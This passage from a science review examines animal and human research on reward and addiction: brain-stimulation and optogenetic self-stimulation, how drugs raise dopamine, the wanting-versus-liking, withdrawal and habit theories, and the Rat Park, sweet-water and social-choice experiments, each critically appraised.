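$R$ is the intensity of the reward, on a scale from 0 to 1. It rises with the pulse frequency $F$ and reaches one half at $F_{hm}$, and $g$ sets how steeply it rises. $P$ is the price. At the price $P_e$, a rat offered the strongest possible reward spends a share of its time working that is halfway between the minimum, $T_{min}$, and the maximum, $T_{max}$. $P_e$ falls if leisure becomes more valuable. The exponent $a$ sets how sharply the rat reacts to a change in payoff. The form of the equation comes from psychologist Richard Herrnstein's matching law, under which animals divide their time between activities according to the reward each one brings.

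Suppose $T$ can range from 0 to 100 per cent, $a$ is 2 and $P_e$ is 10 seconds. The rat then divides its time like this:

| Price | Time working, full reward ($R = 1$) | Time working, half reward ($R = 0.5$) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 80% | 50% |
| 10 seconds | 50% | 20% |
| 20 seconds | 20% | 6% |

Halving the reward has the same effect as doubling the work required to earn it. *Valuation of opportunity costs by rats working for rewarding electrical brain stimulation* explains that an experimenter can therefore offset an increase in required work with stronger stimulation, until the reward reaches its maximum.

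Breton and colleagues tested the model by lengthening each burst from a quarter of a second to a full second. This gives the reward more time to build up, so the model predicted that fewer pulses per second would be enough, which was true in all six rats. The model also predicted that the amount of work the rats would do for the strongest reward would not change, but this was true in only three. Breton and colleagues suggest that the electrode excited two reward pathways at once in the other three.

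A rat that follows this equation keeps considerable control over its behavior at the lever. It weighs the electrical stimulation against resting or grooming, and works less as the effort required increases. The same equation describes rats working for light that directly excites their dopamine cells, according to *Dopamine neurons do not constitute an obligatory stage* (2020).

Comparing electrical and optical stimulation also changed the accepted picture of the circuit. Electrodes in the medial forebrain bundle mostly excite fast fibres that don't contain dopamine, and for decades researchers thought that stimulating these fibres was rewarding because they in turn excited dopamine cells. If so, a drug that prolongs the action of dopamine should affect electrical and optical reward in compatible ways. It didn't, and Pallikaras and Shizgal now favour a model in which the fast fibres and the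 dopamine cells reach the brain's decision-making circuits by separate routes.

Electrode experiments also pose a problem for Redish's model. If every burst of current added an error that no expectation could cancel, the learned values of weak and strong current should both climb to the maximum the brain allows, and an experienced rat should stop preferring one to the other. Shizgal points out that rats keep choosing the stronger current even after long experience. The theory can still hold if the brain learns to counteract the electrode's effect, but then learning can cancel the surge, contrary to Redish's assumption. Shizgal expects the effect of light to be harder to counteract, because light excites the dopamine cells directly.

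### From pleasure centres to wanting

Shizgal argues that a rat pressing a lever to stimulate its brain doesn't show that the current feels good. Animals tend to repeat what gives them pleasure, but it doesn't follow that whatever they repeat is pleasant, since much of what controls behaviour operates below awareness. Most people who watch the rat still assume that it feels pleasure, and Olds titled his 1956 article "Pleasure Centers in the Brain".

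Kent Berridge and Elliot Valenstein tested the pleasure theory in 1991 by stimulating the hypothalamus of rats, which made them eat. Rats, like human babies, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. If the current made the rats eat by making food more pleasant, they should have licked their lips more. They ate more but showed no sign of liking the food more. Robinson and Berridge later explained self-stimulation as wanting without liking. In their theory, dopamine makes a lever, a cue or a food attract attention and effort, whether or not pleasure results.

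The flavour test by Steinberg and colleagues, in which dopamine stimulation did not increase liking, also fits the theory. So does the rat's motivation to seek the current, which fades over a short delay, because a value the rat had merely learned shouldn't drop so fast.

The taste test shows that current doesn't make food more pleasant, but it doesn't rule out that a rat enjoys the current itself, because nobody knows what facial expression would go with that. The neuroscientist Roy Wise, who disputes Berridge's interpretation, thinks pleasure normally, but not always, accompanies the state that rewards produce. Unlike rats, patients with electrodes can describe what they feel, but researchers disagree about how to interpret their reports.

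### Light in place of current

An electrode excites every kind of nerve fibre near its tip. Optogenetics lets researchers excite dopamine cells alone, and rats and mice will work for this stimulation too. In *Sensory Cues Potentiate VTA Dopamine Mediated Reinforcement*, rats learned to stimulate their dopamine cells even without an accompanying light or sound. When a cue was added, they learned faster, stimulated themselves more and responded more vigorously. Stimulating dopamine cells is evidently enough on its own to make rats seek more, but much of the behaviour in a typical experiment may depend on the accompanying cues.

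Blanco-Pozo, Akam and Walton (2024), in *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference*, used a more demanding task and found that a dopamine burst still doesn't fully replace a reward. Mice chose left or right. Each side led to its usual port, upper or lower, 80 per cent of the time and to the other port the rest of the time. For a while one port gave a reward on 80 per cent of visits and the other on 20 per cent, and then the odds changed. A reward at the upper port was a clue that it was currently the better one. The mice used such clues, favouring whichever side usually led to the port where they had just been rewarded, even if they had reached it by choosing the other side.

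On a quarter of the trials, the experimenters used light to excite the mice's dopamine cells at the outcome. This had no detectable effect on the next choice, and the data were about 20 times more likely if the stimulation did nothing than if it acted like a reward. The pulses were strong enough to affect behavior, since the same mice would poke their noses into a port to get them. When the pulses came straight after a left or right choice, the mice were more likely to repeat that choice. Real rewards still guided the mice when their dopamine cells were silenced at the outcome.

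Blanco-Pozo and colleagues conclude that rewards guided choice in this task through the information they gave about the world, which a flash of light in the midbrain does not provide. The mice were highly trained, so dopamine may have mattered earlier, while they were learning how the task was structured. A review from the same year, *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization*, emphasises the many experiments in which exciting dopamine cells made monkeys and rodents repeat an action or a choice. The two views are compatible if a dopamine burst strengthens what the animal has just done without changing its picture of the world. Wireheading would then reproduce only this strengthening effect of a reward, without the information a reward can also give.

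### Persisting through punishment

Animal studies distinguish working hard for a reward from compulsive use, which means continuing to take the reward when punishment comes with it. Pascoli, Terrier and colleagues (2015), in *Sufficiency of Mesolimbic Dopamine Neuron Stimulation for the Progression to Addiction*, tested whether dopamine stimulation alone could produce compulsive use. All the mice learned to press a lever for bursts of light to their dopamine cells, up to 80 times a day for 12 days. They pressed less after an injection of cocaine, as if the drug had already supplied part of the reward. A month after their last stimulation, mice returned to the box still pressed eagerly for the cue light alone.

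The experimenters then paired every third stimulation with a mild electric shock to the feet. By the fourth day of shocks, the mice had split into two groups. Of 34 mice, 23 (68 per cent) kept at least 80 per cent of their earlier intake, 10 cut it by more than 80 per cent, and one fell in between. Among mice that had been taking cocaine instead, 5 of 22 persisted, and none of the 13 mice working for sugar water did.

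Pascoli and colleagues suggest that direct stimulation may be much more addictive than any drug. The comparison with cocaine supports this only for the doses and schedules they used, and light acts faster than an infusion. The sugar result is less informative than it looks, because the experimenters had set the shock at a level that would stop mice from pressing for sugar, and those mice also had unlimited ordinary food. Mice in all three groups had nothing else to do in the box.

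Before the shocks began, the mice that would persist and those that would stop pressed equally often and worked equally hard as each stimulation required more presses. But during training, the mice that later persisted made more useless presses in the five seconds between earning a stimulation and receiving it, as though they couldn't wait. Because this habit developed over several sessions in genetically similar mice, Pascoli and colleagues doubt that vulnerability is wholly inborn.

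The mice that persisted also had unusually active cells in the orbitofrontal cortex, the region that evaluates options. When a drug quieted those cells in 16 new mice, 5 persisted through shock. Without the drug, 14 of the same 16 did. The test without the drug always came second, so further training may explain some of the increase, but 5 of 16 (31 per cent) is also well below the 68 per cent that persisted in the original group.

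In *Stochastic synaptic plasticity underlying compulsion in a model of addiction* (2018), the same laboratory traced persistence to the connection between the orbitofrontal cortex and the dorsal striatum, a deeper region that helps select actions. This connection was stronger in mice that persisted. Strengthening it in mice that had given up made them press compulsively, and weakening it in mice that persisted had the opposite effect. These interventions are much stronger evidence of a cause than a difference between the two groups. In a follow-up with cocaine, *Cell-type specific synaptic plasticity in dorsal striatum* (2022), Pascoli, Hiver and colleagues again found that only a fraction of mice persisted, and that connections onto cells in the dorsal striatum had changed in those that did.

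The superior colliculus, a midbrain region that helps animals detect and react to threats, can also affect whether mice keep stimulating themselves despite shocks. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Superior colliculus modulates the compulsion in a model of addiction with foot-shock*, recorded from it while mice stimulated their dopamine cells and received shocks, and found weaker responses in the mice that persisted. When they quieted the region in 20 mice, the number that persisted rose from 6 to 16. Exciting it in 24 others lowered the number from 12 to 7. The second change could be due to chance, although the persisters in that group took fewer stimulations (p = 0.002). In both experiments the mice had already been through one round of shocks, so experience may have contributed.

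In this study too, persisters and quitters worked equally hard for stimulation when no shock was involved, and they were equally sensitive to pain. The persisters did take more stimulation during training, which Pascoli and colleagues had not seen. The results fit better with an explanation in which the reward is worth about the same to all the mice, but the threat of a shock has less influence on what some of them do. Dezfouli and colleagues' model instead explains indifference to punishment by a drug value so large that it outweighs the shock. If that were the whole explanation, the persisters should have worked harder for stimulation even before the shocks began.

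## Laboratory studies of how drugs act on reward circuits

A drug spreads through the whole brain and acts on many kinds of cell, unlike the light in the optogenetic experiments. Most addictive drugs do, however, also raise dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, as the light does.

### From the drug to dopamine

Di Chiara and Imperato (1988), in *Drugs abused by humans preferentially increase synaptic dopamine concentrations*, measured dopamine in freely moving rats by microdialysis, in which a thin probe in the brain collects fluid for chemical analysis. Opiates, alcohol, nicotine, amphetamine and cocaine all raised dopamine, and raised it more in the accumbens than in the caudate nucleus, a region involved in movement. Among the drugs tested for comparison, which people don't abuse, an antidepressant, an antihistamine and atropine left dopamine unchanged, and three opioid-like drugs with unpleasant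 effects lowered it. The exception was haloperidol, an antipsychotic, which also raised dopamine, but no more in the accumbens than in the caudate, and it sedated the rats.

*The Mechanistic Classification of Addictive Drugs* (Lüscher and Ungless, 2006) groups the drugs by the molecular target through which they raise dopamine. Cocaine and amphetamine both act on the transporter, the protein that carries released dopamine back into the cell. Cocaine blocks it, while amphetamine makes it run backwards. In *Amphetamine, cocaine, phencyclidine and nomifensine increase extracellular dopamine concentrations*, Carboni and Di Chiara (1989) gave rats a drug that silences dopamine cells, or removed the calcium that the cells need for normal release. Either step prevented cocaine from raising dopamine but did not stop amphetamine. Cocaine therefore amplifies the cells' normal dopamine release, while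 amphetamine does not need it. The surge in Redish's model may describe amphetamine better than cocaine.

Opioids inhibit the neighbouring cells that normally suppress dopamine cells. Nicotine excites dopamine cells through receptors on their surface. When researchers deleted one component of those receptors, nicotine no longer released dopamine and the animals took less nicotine. Restoring the component made nicotine rewarding again. Alcohol acts on several receptors at once, and it inhibits some dopamine cells while exciting others.

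| Reward | Main route | Dopamine compared with resting level |
|---|---|---|
| Cocaine | Blocks the transporter | more than 4 times |
| Amphetamine | Reverses the transporter | more than 4 times |
| Heroin | Quiets cells that inhibit dopamine cells | more than 3 times |
| Nicotine | Excites dopamine cells | 1.5 to 2 times |
| Alcohol | Several receptors at once | up to 1.5 to 2 times |
| Food | The senses | about 1.4 times |
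| Current in the lateral hypothalamus | Electrode | about 1.4 times |

Wise and Jordan (2021) collected the drug figures, all from laboratory animals, in *Dopamine, behavior, and addiction*. The last two rows come from a rat study, *Food reward and cocaine increase extracellular dopamine in the nucleus accumbens* (1988).

The bottom row is surprising because rats press a lever thousands of times an hour for current in this region, yet it raised dopamine only about as much as eating did. So the size of the rise can't be the only thing that makes a reward compelling. The measured rise may be small partly because microdialysis averages over minutes and misses the brief bursts that seem to drive learning. Pallikaras and Shizgal favour another explanation, that much of the reward from current doesn't pass through dopamine cells. Timing and repetition probably matter too, since the accumbens responds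 less to a food the animal has recently had but responds to a drug again at each dose.

Wise and Jordan describe reward seeking as rising and then falling as dopamine increases. An animal with too little dopamine doesn't look for rewards, and one whose level has doubled or tripled loses interest for a while. Rats with free access to heroin usually take the next dose when their dopamine drops below about twice its resting level.

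### Whether opioids need dopamine

In *Opiate versus psychostimulant addiction* (2011), Badiani, Belin and colleagues dispute the common assumption that opioids are rewarding because they raise dopamine. They rely heavily on two experiments from the early 1980s in which rats pressed a lever for heroin or cocaine.

In one experiment, low doses of a drug that blocks dopamine receptors made rats take more cocaine, presumably to make up for its weaker effect, but did not change how much heroin rats took. A higher dose reduced intake of both drugs, but it also sedated the animals. In a second experiment, researchers destroyed dopamine fibres in the nucleus accumbens. Rats working for cocaine gradually stopped pressing the lever over the following days, much as they would if it no longer delivered anything. Rats working for heroin recovered and kept pressing.

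Wise and Jordan still call heroin use clearly dependent on dopamine. They point out that the blocking drug also acts on receptors through which dopamine cells limit their own activity, so the cells release more dopamine, which may partly offset the block. They also cite experiments in which animals came to prefer a place where they had received opioids, unless they were also given a dopamine blocker. Badiani and colleagues find that literature inconsistent because in some studies the blocker prevented this preference only in rats already dependent on heroin.

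The objection about self-restraint doesn't apply to the lesion results, which are harder to explain away. Some human evidence points the same way. In a 2008 scanning study by Daglish and colleagues, people in treatment for heroin addiction felt a marked high after a heroin injection, but the scans showed no increase in dopamine in the striatum, the larger region that includes the accumbens. The participants were taking methadone, itself an opioid, which might have dulled the dopamine response, though it evidently didn't abolish the high.

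Results for alcohol are also puzzling, because dopamine blockers make rats press less for it, yet destroying almost all the dopamine terminals in the accumbens made no difference, according to the review *The Neurobiology of Addiction*. The review also describes rats that took more heroin to compensate when a drug blocked their opioid receptors, as rats do with cocaine when given dopamine blockers. Most likely, opioids raise dopamine but are also rewarding through opioid receptors further along the circuit. If so, drugs can bypass the senses at more than one point, and a theory based on dopamine will fit cocaine better than heroin.

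### Wanting more without enjoying it more

If dopamine doesn't account for all reward, it may not account for pleasure either. *What is the role of dopamine in reward* (Berridge and Robinson, 1998) reports an experiment that destroyed up to 99 per cent of the dopamine in the accumbens and the rest of the striatum in rats. The rats no longer tried to eat, but they licked their lips as much as before when the experimenters put something sweet in their mouths.

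People can report wanting and liking separately. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (Berridge, 2018) reviews studies that lowered volunteers' dopamine with drugs or a special diet. The volunteers then wanted food, cocaine or heroin less, but rated them just as pleasurable. L-DOPA, a medicine that the brain converts into dopamine, didn't lead ordinary people to report more pleasure. After people took L-DOPA or amphetamine, the size of their dopamine surge correlated with how much of the drug they wanted next, but only poorly with how much they liked it. In one study, people addicted to cocaine worked for cocaine infusions too weak to feel, and chose them over salt water.

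This is fairly strong evidence that wanting and pleasure can diverge in people, although Berridge is reviewing support for his own theory. The main weakness is the reliance on ratings. Berridge argues in the same review that people are often poor judges of their own emotions, which could partly explain the failure to detect more pleasure. *Reconceptualizing anhedonia* (Rømer Thomsen, Whybrow and Kringelbach, 2015) describes a questionnaire that asks people to think of their favourite food, sexual activity and drug, then rate how pleasant each would be and how much they want it. At the time, nobody had properly tested whether it measured the two reliably. Someone in the middle of a craving may find it hard to judge how pleasant something would be separately from how much they want it.

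In Robinson and Berridge's incentive-sensitisation theory of addiction, this separation widens with repeated drug use. Robinson had found that repeated doses can make dopamine systems more reactive, so that the same drug releases more dopamine than it did at first. According to the theory, this is why a user's wanting grows while the pleasure stays level or fades. Drug cues trigger the strongest wanting, especially when the person is stressed or excited. The sensitisation can last for years, and it grows over the first weeks without the drug. Similarly, after rats have had long daily access to a drug, their lever-pressing for a cue once paired with it increases the longer they go without the drug.

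The best evidence against the theory comes from people who are already addicted. Volkow and colleagues (2019), in *The neuroscience of drug reward and addiction*, report that taking the drug raises dopamine less in these people than in others, whereas sensitisation would seem to require a larger rise. Berridge replies that tolerance hides sensitisation for as long as a person keeps using. A second reply is that cues may act differently from the drug itself. Brain scans of people addicted to cocaine showed that images and objects linked to the drug released dopamine in the dorsal striatum, even though such people's dopamine response is weaker overall. Both replies are reasonable, but they make the theory compatible with either a stronger or a weaker response in current users, so a fair test would have to follow people through months of abstinence.

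Opioids also pose a problem for the sensitisation account. Repeated amphetamine or cocaine makes neurons in a rat's nucleus accumbens grow more branches, which looks like a lasting physical trace of sensitisation. Badiani and colleagues point out that morphine reduces this branching. If both kinds of drug lead to addiction by making dopamine systems more reactive, the growth of new branches can't be the mechanism.

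### Use as relief from distress

A user might also take a drug because being without it has become miserable. Richard Solomon and John Corbit proposed in the 1970s that any strong feeling triggers an opposing one that returns the person to balance, and that the opposing feeling grows with repetition. George Koob and Michel Le Moal extended this idea, proposing that heavy use eventually shifts the balance point. In their account, the drug becomes less rewarding, and stress systems in and around the amygdala keep the user's mood below its earlier level. They call this process allostasis. It resembles the raised baseline in Dezfouli and colleagues' model, except that in allostasis the brain also actively produces distress.

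The standard experiment compares rats that can take cocaine for a short session each day with rats that have a long one. Intake stays steady in the first group and climbs in the second. Researchers then use brain stimulation to measure how sensitive the rats are to reward. After long-term drug use, the weakest current a rat will work for seems to rise, as if rewards in general had lost some of their value.

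A taste experiment by Wheeler's group, which Wise and Jordan describe, gives a more direct sign of distress. The experimenters fed a flavoured solution into rats' mouths for 30 or 45 minutes before a two-hour session in which the rats could give themselves either cocaine or plain salt water. After several days, rats still licked when given the flavour that came before salt water, but gaped, as they do at bitter quinine, when given the flavour that came before cocaine. Their dopamine also fell while they tasted it. Wise and Jordan stress that the flavour signalled a long wait for the drug. Having to wait for cocaine had apparently become unpleasant, which is close to what the theory requires.

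The simplest objection to explaining addiction by withdrawal is that people relapse long after withdrawal has passed. Dopamine measurements also give this explanation little support. Crippens and Robinson (1994), in *Withdrawal from morphine or amphetamine*, found no change in rats' resting dopamine after 24 hours without amphetamine. Badiani and colleagues cite other work in which withdrawal from either kind of drug lowered dopamine for a few days. Even if that is right, a few days is too short to explain relapse a year later. Berridge adds that lower dopamine wouldn't mean less pleasure anyway. In rats, rising intake doesn't predict which animals will later keep taking cocaine despite punishment, and it isn't necessary for them to do so.

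Relief from withdrawal is still a good explanation for much daily use among people who are physically dependent on alcohol or opioids, but it is a much weaker explanation for why someone who has been well for a year starts using again.

### Habit and its limits

Barry Everitt and Trevor Robbins attribute the shift from planning to habit to a change in which part of the dorsal striatum controls behavior. Planned action depends on the inner part, the dorsomedial striatum, and habit depends on the outer part, the dorsolateral striatum. To study the shift, experimenters separate seeking a drug from taking it. A rat presses one lever for the chance to press a second, and only the second delivers the drug.

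With enough training, rats kept pressing the first lever for cocaine even after experimenters had devalued what it led to. When the outer striatum was switched off, the rats took account of the devaluation again, so they must have retained that knowledge despite the habit. In similar work with alcohol, the outer striatum came to control seeking within four to seven weeks. When seeking sometimes brought a shock, most rats stopped and no longer relied on the outer striatum, but the few that persisted still did.

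An experiment with cocaine counts against the habit theory of addiction. To get the drug, rats had to solve changing puzzles, with different sequences of lever presses, nose pokes and wheel turns, so they had little opportunity to form a habit. Their drug seeking remained planned, yet some still took cocaine despite shocks. Defenders of the theory reply that the shocks followed only the simple nose poke that delivered the drug, not the puzzle-solving. In their view, the experiment shows that compulsive taking doesn't need a habit, but it doesn't test whether compulsive seeking does.

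In *Dopamine signaling in the dorsomedial striatum promotes compulsive behavior*, Seiler, Cosme and colleagues (2022) punished reward seeking in mice, using sugar rather than a drug as the reward. The mice poked their noses into a port for sugar that became available about once a minute, at irregular intervals. This schedule is known to build habits. In two test sessions, about two weeks apart, each poke carried a one-in-three risk of shock. Of 36 mice, 9 tolerated many shocks in both sessions, 9 did so only in the second, and 18 gave up early in both.

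Seiler and colleagues found that dopamine mattered more in the inner striatum than in the outer striatum, the opposite of what would be expected if habit were responsible. Mice whose dopamine fibres in the inner striatum responded most differently to rewarded and unrewarded pokes took the most shocks (r = 0.53). Boosting that signal with light made mice resistant to punishment sooner, and suppressing it delayed the change. Boosting dopamine in the outer striatum had no effect. In 20 of the mice, the team also tested whether they could stop poking to get sugar. Poor performance on this task was not significantly correlated with tolerance of shocks (r = 0.42), but a sample this small could easily miss a real link.

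Half of these mice came to endure shocks for sugar, whereas none did in Pascoli and colleagues' experiment. The two experiments used different schedules, and an irregular one seems to be enough to make some animals endure considerable pain for an ordinary reward. Compulsive use in a mouse therefore doesn't prove that the reward bypassed its senses.

Evidence from people is just as divided. In one brain-scanning study, patients addicted to alcohol showed less activity than other people in areas linked to planning, and more in an area linked to habit. But Hogarth and colleagues found that people who used several drugs worked less for food or water once they had had enough of it, as people acting on a plan would. This result covers only food and water, so the same people may still pursue drugs out of habit.

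### Stronger drive or weaker control

Habit explains why someone starts to reach for a drug, but not why they continue when it harms them, since most people can interrupt a harmful habit. Volkow and colleagues attribute much of this difficulty in stopping to the prefrontal cortex. They argue that repeated drug use alters the circuits linking it to the striatum and, in vulnerable people, leads to addiction. Brain scans of people addicted to cocaine show less activity in frontal regions, and less grey matter in those who have used it longer.

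Nearly all these scans were taken after years of drug use, and they compare users with people who may have differed from them before the drug use began. Ersche and colleagues scanned people addicted to stimulants and their siblings who did not take drugs. Both groups had less white matter than unrelated volunteers in a frontal area that helps to stop an action. Drugs can't have caused this in the siblings, so some of the users' deficit probably existed before their first dose. The link between grey matter and years of use is also ambiguous, because people with less control may keep using for longer.

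After long cocaine use, some rats kept seeking the drug despite shocks. Cells in their prelimbic cortex, part of the prefrontal cortex, were unusually inactive. Exciting those cells with light made these rats seek less cocaine, and silencing the cells in the other rats made them seek more. This suggests that low prelimbic activity helps cause the persistent seeking, but the prelimbic cortex also plays a part in feeling pain, and the experimenters didn't check whether the light had changed how much the shocks hurt.

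Another team damaged parts of rats' prefrontal cortex before the animals were given any cocaine, and the damage did not increase the share that became compulsive. In rats, then, loss of control appears to develop with drug use, which seems at odds with the findings in human siblings.

The optogenetic studies suggest nearly the opposite fault, a strengthened connection from the orbitofrontal cortex to the dorsal striatum. On this view, a compulsive animal deliberately pursues the reward and overvalues it relative to the shock, whereas on the other view it acts out of a habit that the cortex no longer stops.

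Three explanations could reconcile these findings. Strengthening may come first and the losses only after years of heavy use, which would put the mice in the optogenetic studies at a much earlier stage than the people in the brain-scanning studies. Alternatively, drugs may do broader damage than light does, since amphetamine reaches many kinds of cell and may be toxic to some of them. Or the strengthening and the losses may occur together. Rats that took methamphetamine despite shocks had more activity in a pathway from the orbitofrontal cortex to the inner striatum, and less in another pathway from the prefrontal cortex. Measuring the same animals repeatedly, from the first dose to the last, would help decide among these explanations.

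The shock test does not work for heroin because opioids dull pain, so most evidence about compulsion comes from stimulants and alcohol. Even with cocaine, few animals become compulsive. In 2004, Deroche-Gamonet, Belin and Piazza counted a rat as addicted only if it worked unusually hard for cocaine, kept responding when a signal showed that none was available, and continued despite shocks. After about three months of use, roughly one rat in five met all three criteria. Like most animals in this research, these rats had a lever that delivered the drug and little else to do. They may have kept pressing through shocks because cocaine had changed their brains or because they had no better alternative.

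## Animal experiments that offer an alternative to the drug

The popular picture of the doomed addict owes a lot to experiments that gave animals unlimited access to a drug. In 1985 Michael Bozarth and Roy Wise let rats inject themselves intravenously with heroin or cocaine at any hour for 30 days. By the end, 36 per cent of the heroin rats and 90 per cent of the cocaine rats had died. The experiment shows how dangerous an unlimited supply can be, but it is weak evidence about preference because the rats had almost nothing else to do.

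In 1978, Aigner and Balster let rhesus monkeys choose between an injection of cocaine and 5 grams of food every 15 minutes, day and night. The monkeys chose cocaine almost every time, even when hungry. The experimenters stopped after eight days because they feared for the animals' health. According to *Is a Sweetened Water Solution More Reinforcing than Cocaine?*, published by Oxford University Press, few researchers on compulsive cocaine use have since offered animals a choice.

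### Rat Park

Bruce Alexander, a psychologist at Simon Fraser University in British Columbia, suspected that the cage was to blame. His group built Rat Park, a plywood enclosure of 8.8 square metres with cedar shavings, boxes and empty cans on the floor, where males and females lived together. The comparison rats lived alone in standard cages measuring 18 by 25 centimetres.

The drug was morphine dissolved in the drinking water, which makes it bitter. In the first experiment, published in 1978, 32 rats could choose between plain water and morphine solution for three weeks, and both the isolated rats and those in the colony drank almost nothing but water. The experimenters then gave them only morphine solution for 57 days, during which the colony rats drank more morphine than the isolated ones. The famous difference appeared afterwards, on days when the rats could choose water again, as morphine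 intake rose among the isolated rats and fell in the colony. In *Rat Park*, a reassessment of the whole series, Gage and Sumnall (2019) point out that the heaviest drinkers were the isolated females, and that deaths had left only two of them.

*The Cage of Modernity* (Gibson, 2026), a history of the experiments, reports that the Vancouver Sun covered them under the headline "Contented Rat Rejects Heroin". The drug was actually morphine, and the rats described as contented still drank some of it.

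Alexander, Beyerstein and colleagues (1981) ran a better experiment in *Effect of Early and Later Colony Housing on Oral Ingestion of Morphine*. They raised 32 rats either alone or in the colony, moved half of each group to the other housing at 65 days of age, and then offered water alongside morphine in sugar solution. How much morphine a rat drank depended far more on where it lived during the test than on where it had grown up. Isolated males drank 19 times as much morphine as colony males at one concentration and 6 times as much at a weaker one. At the weaker concentration, every isolated male averaged more than every colony male. Females showed a similar but less clear difference.

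In the individual figures that Alexander and colleagues printed, males that had moved from isolation into the colony drank about 4 milligrams per kilogram of body weight on their first day with the weaker solution. By the fifth day they were drinking about 25, not far below the 32 of males that had lived alone throughout. With four rats in each group this could be noise, but Alexander and colleagues noticed the upward trend and conceded that a longer test might shrink the effect. An electronic fault also destroyed three of the five days of data behind the 19-fold figure, and three of the five days of data on quinine, a bitter substance used to check whether the rats were simply avoiding the taste.

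Alexander's group proposed that colony rats in Rat Park avoid morphine because it interferes with mating, fighting and nest building. This differs a little from the usual reading of the experiment, that a good life is more attractive than a drug, and *"A Walk on the Wild Side" of Addiction* (2019) stresses the distinction. On the group's unproven account, morphine offered the rats little benefit and interfered with their social behavior, so they did not have to give up anything they badly wanted by avoiding it.

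### The attempts to repeat it

Petrie (1996), in *Environment Is Not the Most Important Variable in Determining Oral Morphine Consumption*, repeated the experiment twice, with 20 isolated rats and 20 colony rats each time. The first attempt used a computerised drinking station, but the second was not automated, so Petrie could measure only the colony's total intake. The table gives the average daily intake per rat, in grams of solution. All the solutions contained 10 per cent sugar.

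| Solution | First attempt: isolated | First attempt: colony | Second attempt: isolated | Second attempt: colony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinine, no morphine | 33.4 | 75.0 | 26.3 | 10.4 |
| Morphine, 1 mg/ml | 0.0 | 3.6 | 0.3 | 4.3 |
| Morphine, 0.5 mg/ml | 0.5 | 1.3 | 9.4 | 3.0 |
| Morphine, 0.25 mg/ml | 15.7 | 18.3 | 17.4 | 10.9 |
| Morphine, 0.125 mg/ml | 30.2 | 42.8 | 44.4 | 33.1 |

Petrie counts both attempts as failures to replicate. That is fair for the first, in which the only significant difference in morphine intake was in the opposite direction to Rat Park's. The second looks more like a weaker version of the Rat Park result, since the isolated rats drank more at three of the four concentrations. But the quinine row shows that in both attempts, the group that drank more of the bitter solution without morphine also drank more of the three weaker morphine solutions. The groups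 may therefore have differed mainly in how much bitterness they would tolerate to get sugar.

Petrie blames genetics, because the supplier had replaced its breeding colony in November 1979, after Alexander's group had finished collecting data. Gage and Sumnall also point out problems with the original design. The experimenters weighed bottles for the isolated rats but counted drops for the colony, so unnoticed leaks could have created a difference between the groups. The published papers also leave out what happened to any pups born in the colony, although pregnancy and nursing change how much a female drinks. A 1976 study had found that enriched rearing had no effect on morphine intake, and that rats from the enriched environment drank more cocaine solution than the others.

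Injecting the drug avoids the problem of taste. Bozarth, Murray and Wise (1989), in *Influence of Housing Conditions on the Acquisition of Intravenous Heroin and Cocaine*, kept rats either alone or in groups of ten, and gave each rat two hours a day by itself with a lever that delivered the drug. In the first week, 63 per cent of the isolated rats and 35 per cent of the grouped rats took more heroin than rats typically take of salt water. By the fifth week the figures were 91 and 82 per cent, and the two groups were taking similar amounts. With cocaine, housing made no difference at any point. (Gage and Sumnall cite this experiment as support for Rat Park and describe the isolated rats as quicker to learn to take cocaine, but the published results show that only for heroin.)

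Bozarth and colleagues showed that rats don't need to be isolated to find heroin rewarding. They did not quite test Alexander's idea, because their grouped rats lived in a plain steel cage and were alone in the test box. Richer housing does seem to help in other ways, for instance by making rats less likely to return to a drug after stress. Rat Park is weak evidence because it used too few rats, too many comparisons and a drug that most rats won't drink without sugar.

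### Sweet water or cocaine

A cleaner test makes an animal choose between two levers that deliver different rewards. Lenoir, Serre and colleagues (2007), in *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward*, gave rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty a choice between a dose of cocaine into a vein and 20 seconds to drink water sweetened with saccharin, which has no calories. Each day the rats tried each lever twice and then made eight choices, ten minutes apart. They preferred the sweet water from the second day, and 94 per cent ended up preferring it. When the alternative was plain water, they preferred cocaine.

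The rats' preference for sweet water didn't change when Lenoir and colleagues raised the cocaine dose sixfold, to half the amount that causes convulsions, so a low dose probably doesn't explain it. The rats may have been choosing whichever reward worked sooner, since the sweet water arrived in under 2 seconds and cocaine took about 6 to have a visible effect. But when the sweet water was delayed by as much as 18 seconds, they chose it only slightly less often and still preferred it to cocaine. The preference grew when both rewards required eight presses instead of two.

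Long exposure to cocaine affected rats' later choices less than almost any theory of addiction would predict. Eleven rats had access to cocaine for six hours a day over 18 days, and their daily intake more than tripled. When they were then offered a choice between cocaine and sweet water, all of them stopped preferring cocaine within ten days. If each dose added to the drug's value, as in Redish's model, the long exposure should have made them more likely to choose it. The rats also didn't choose by the size of the dopamine rise, which is much larger with cocaine than with sweet water.

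In *Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats*, Serge Ahmed's group, which had also run the 2007 experiments, showed that rats would switch from sweet water to cocaine if sweet water took enough extra work. Cocaine always took two presses, while the number required for sweet water rose to as much as 16 times that before the rats switched. The group also pooled its experiments and found a minority of rats that kept choosing cocaine, even when they were hungry and the alternative was real sugar. They made up fewer than 15 per cent of the rats with the heaviest past use. That is close to the 17 per cent of rats that met all three of Deroche-Gamonet's criteria for addiction, though similar percentages don't prove that these are the same kind of rat.

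Saccharin is an awkward alternative to cocaine because its sweetness signals food but it provides no calories. Rats that choose saccharin over cocaine have arguably swapped one hijacked reward for another. Lenoir and colleagues more or less agree, and speculate that intense sweetness overstimulates taste receptors that evolved where sugar was scarce. They found the same preference with ordinary sugar, which does have calories, but sugar water is still much sweeter than anything a rat would normally find.

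### Company instead of the drug

Contact with another rat is a better alternative in this respect, because only the door is artificial. Marco Venniro and colleagues describe the experiments in *Volitional social interaction prevents drug addiction in rat models* (2018). One lever gave an infusion of methamphetamine or heroin, and the other opened a door to a companion. NIDA, the US drug-research institute that ran the study, reports in its summary, *Rats Prefer Social Interaction to Heroin or Methamphetamine* (2019), that the rats chose the door more than 90 per cent of the time, even after many days of taking methamphetamine.

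Loneliness doesn't seem to explain this, because the preference held whether or not the rats lived with others. It also held for both sexes and across drug doses. Making the rats wait for the companion, or punishing them for choosing it, weakened the preference. Rats with the highest scores on a scale modelled on the diagnostic criteria for addiction were no more easily deterred by the delay or punishment than the rest. Either the scale doesn't measure what matters in addiction, or addiction in a rat has little to do with what it will give up for company.

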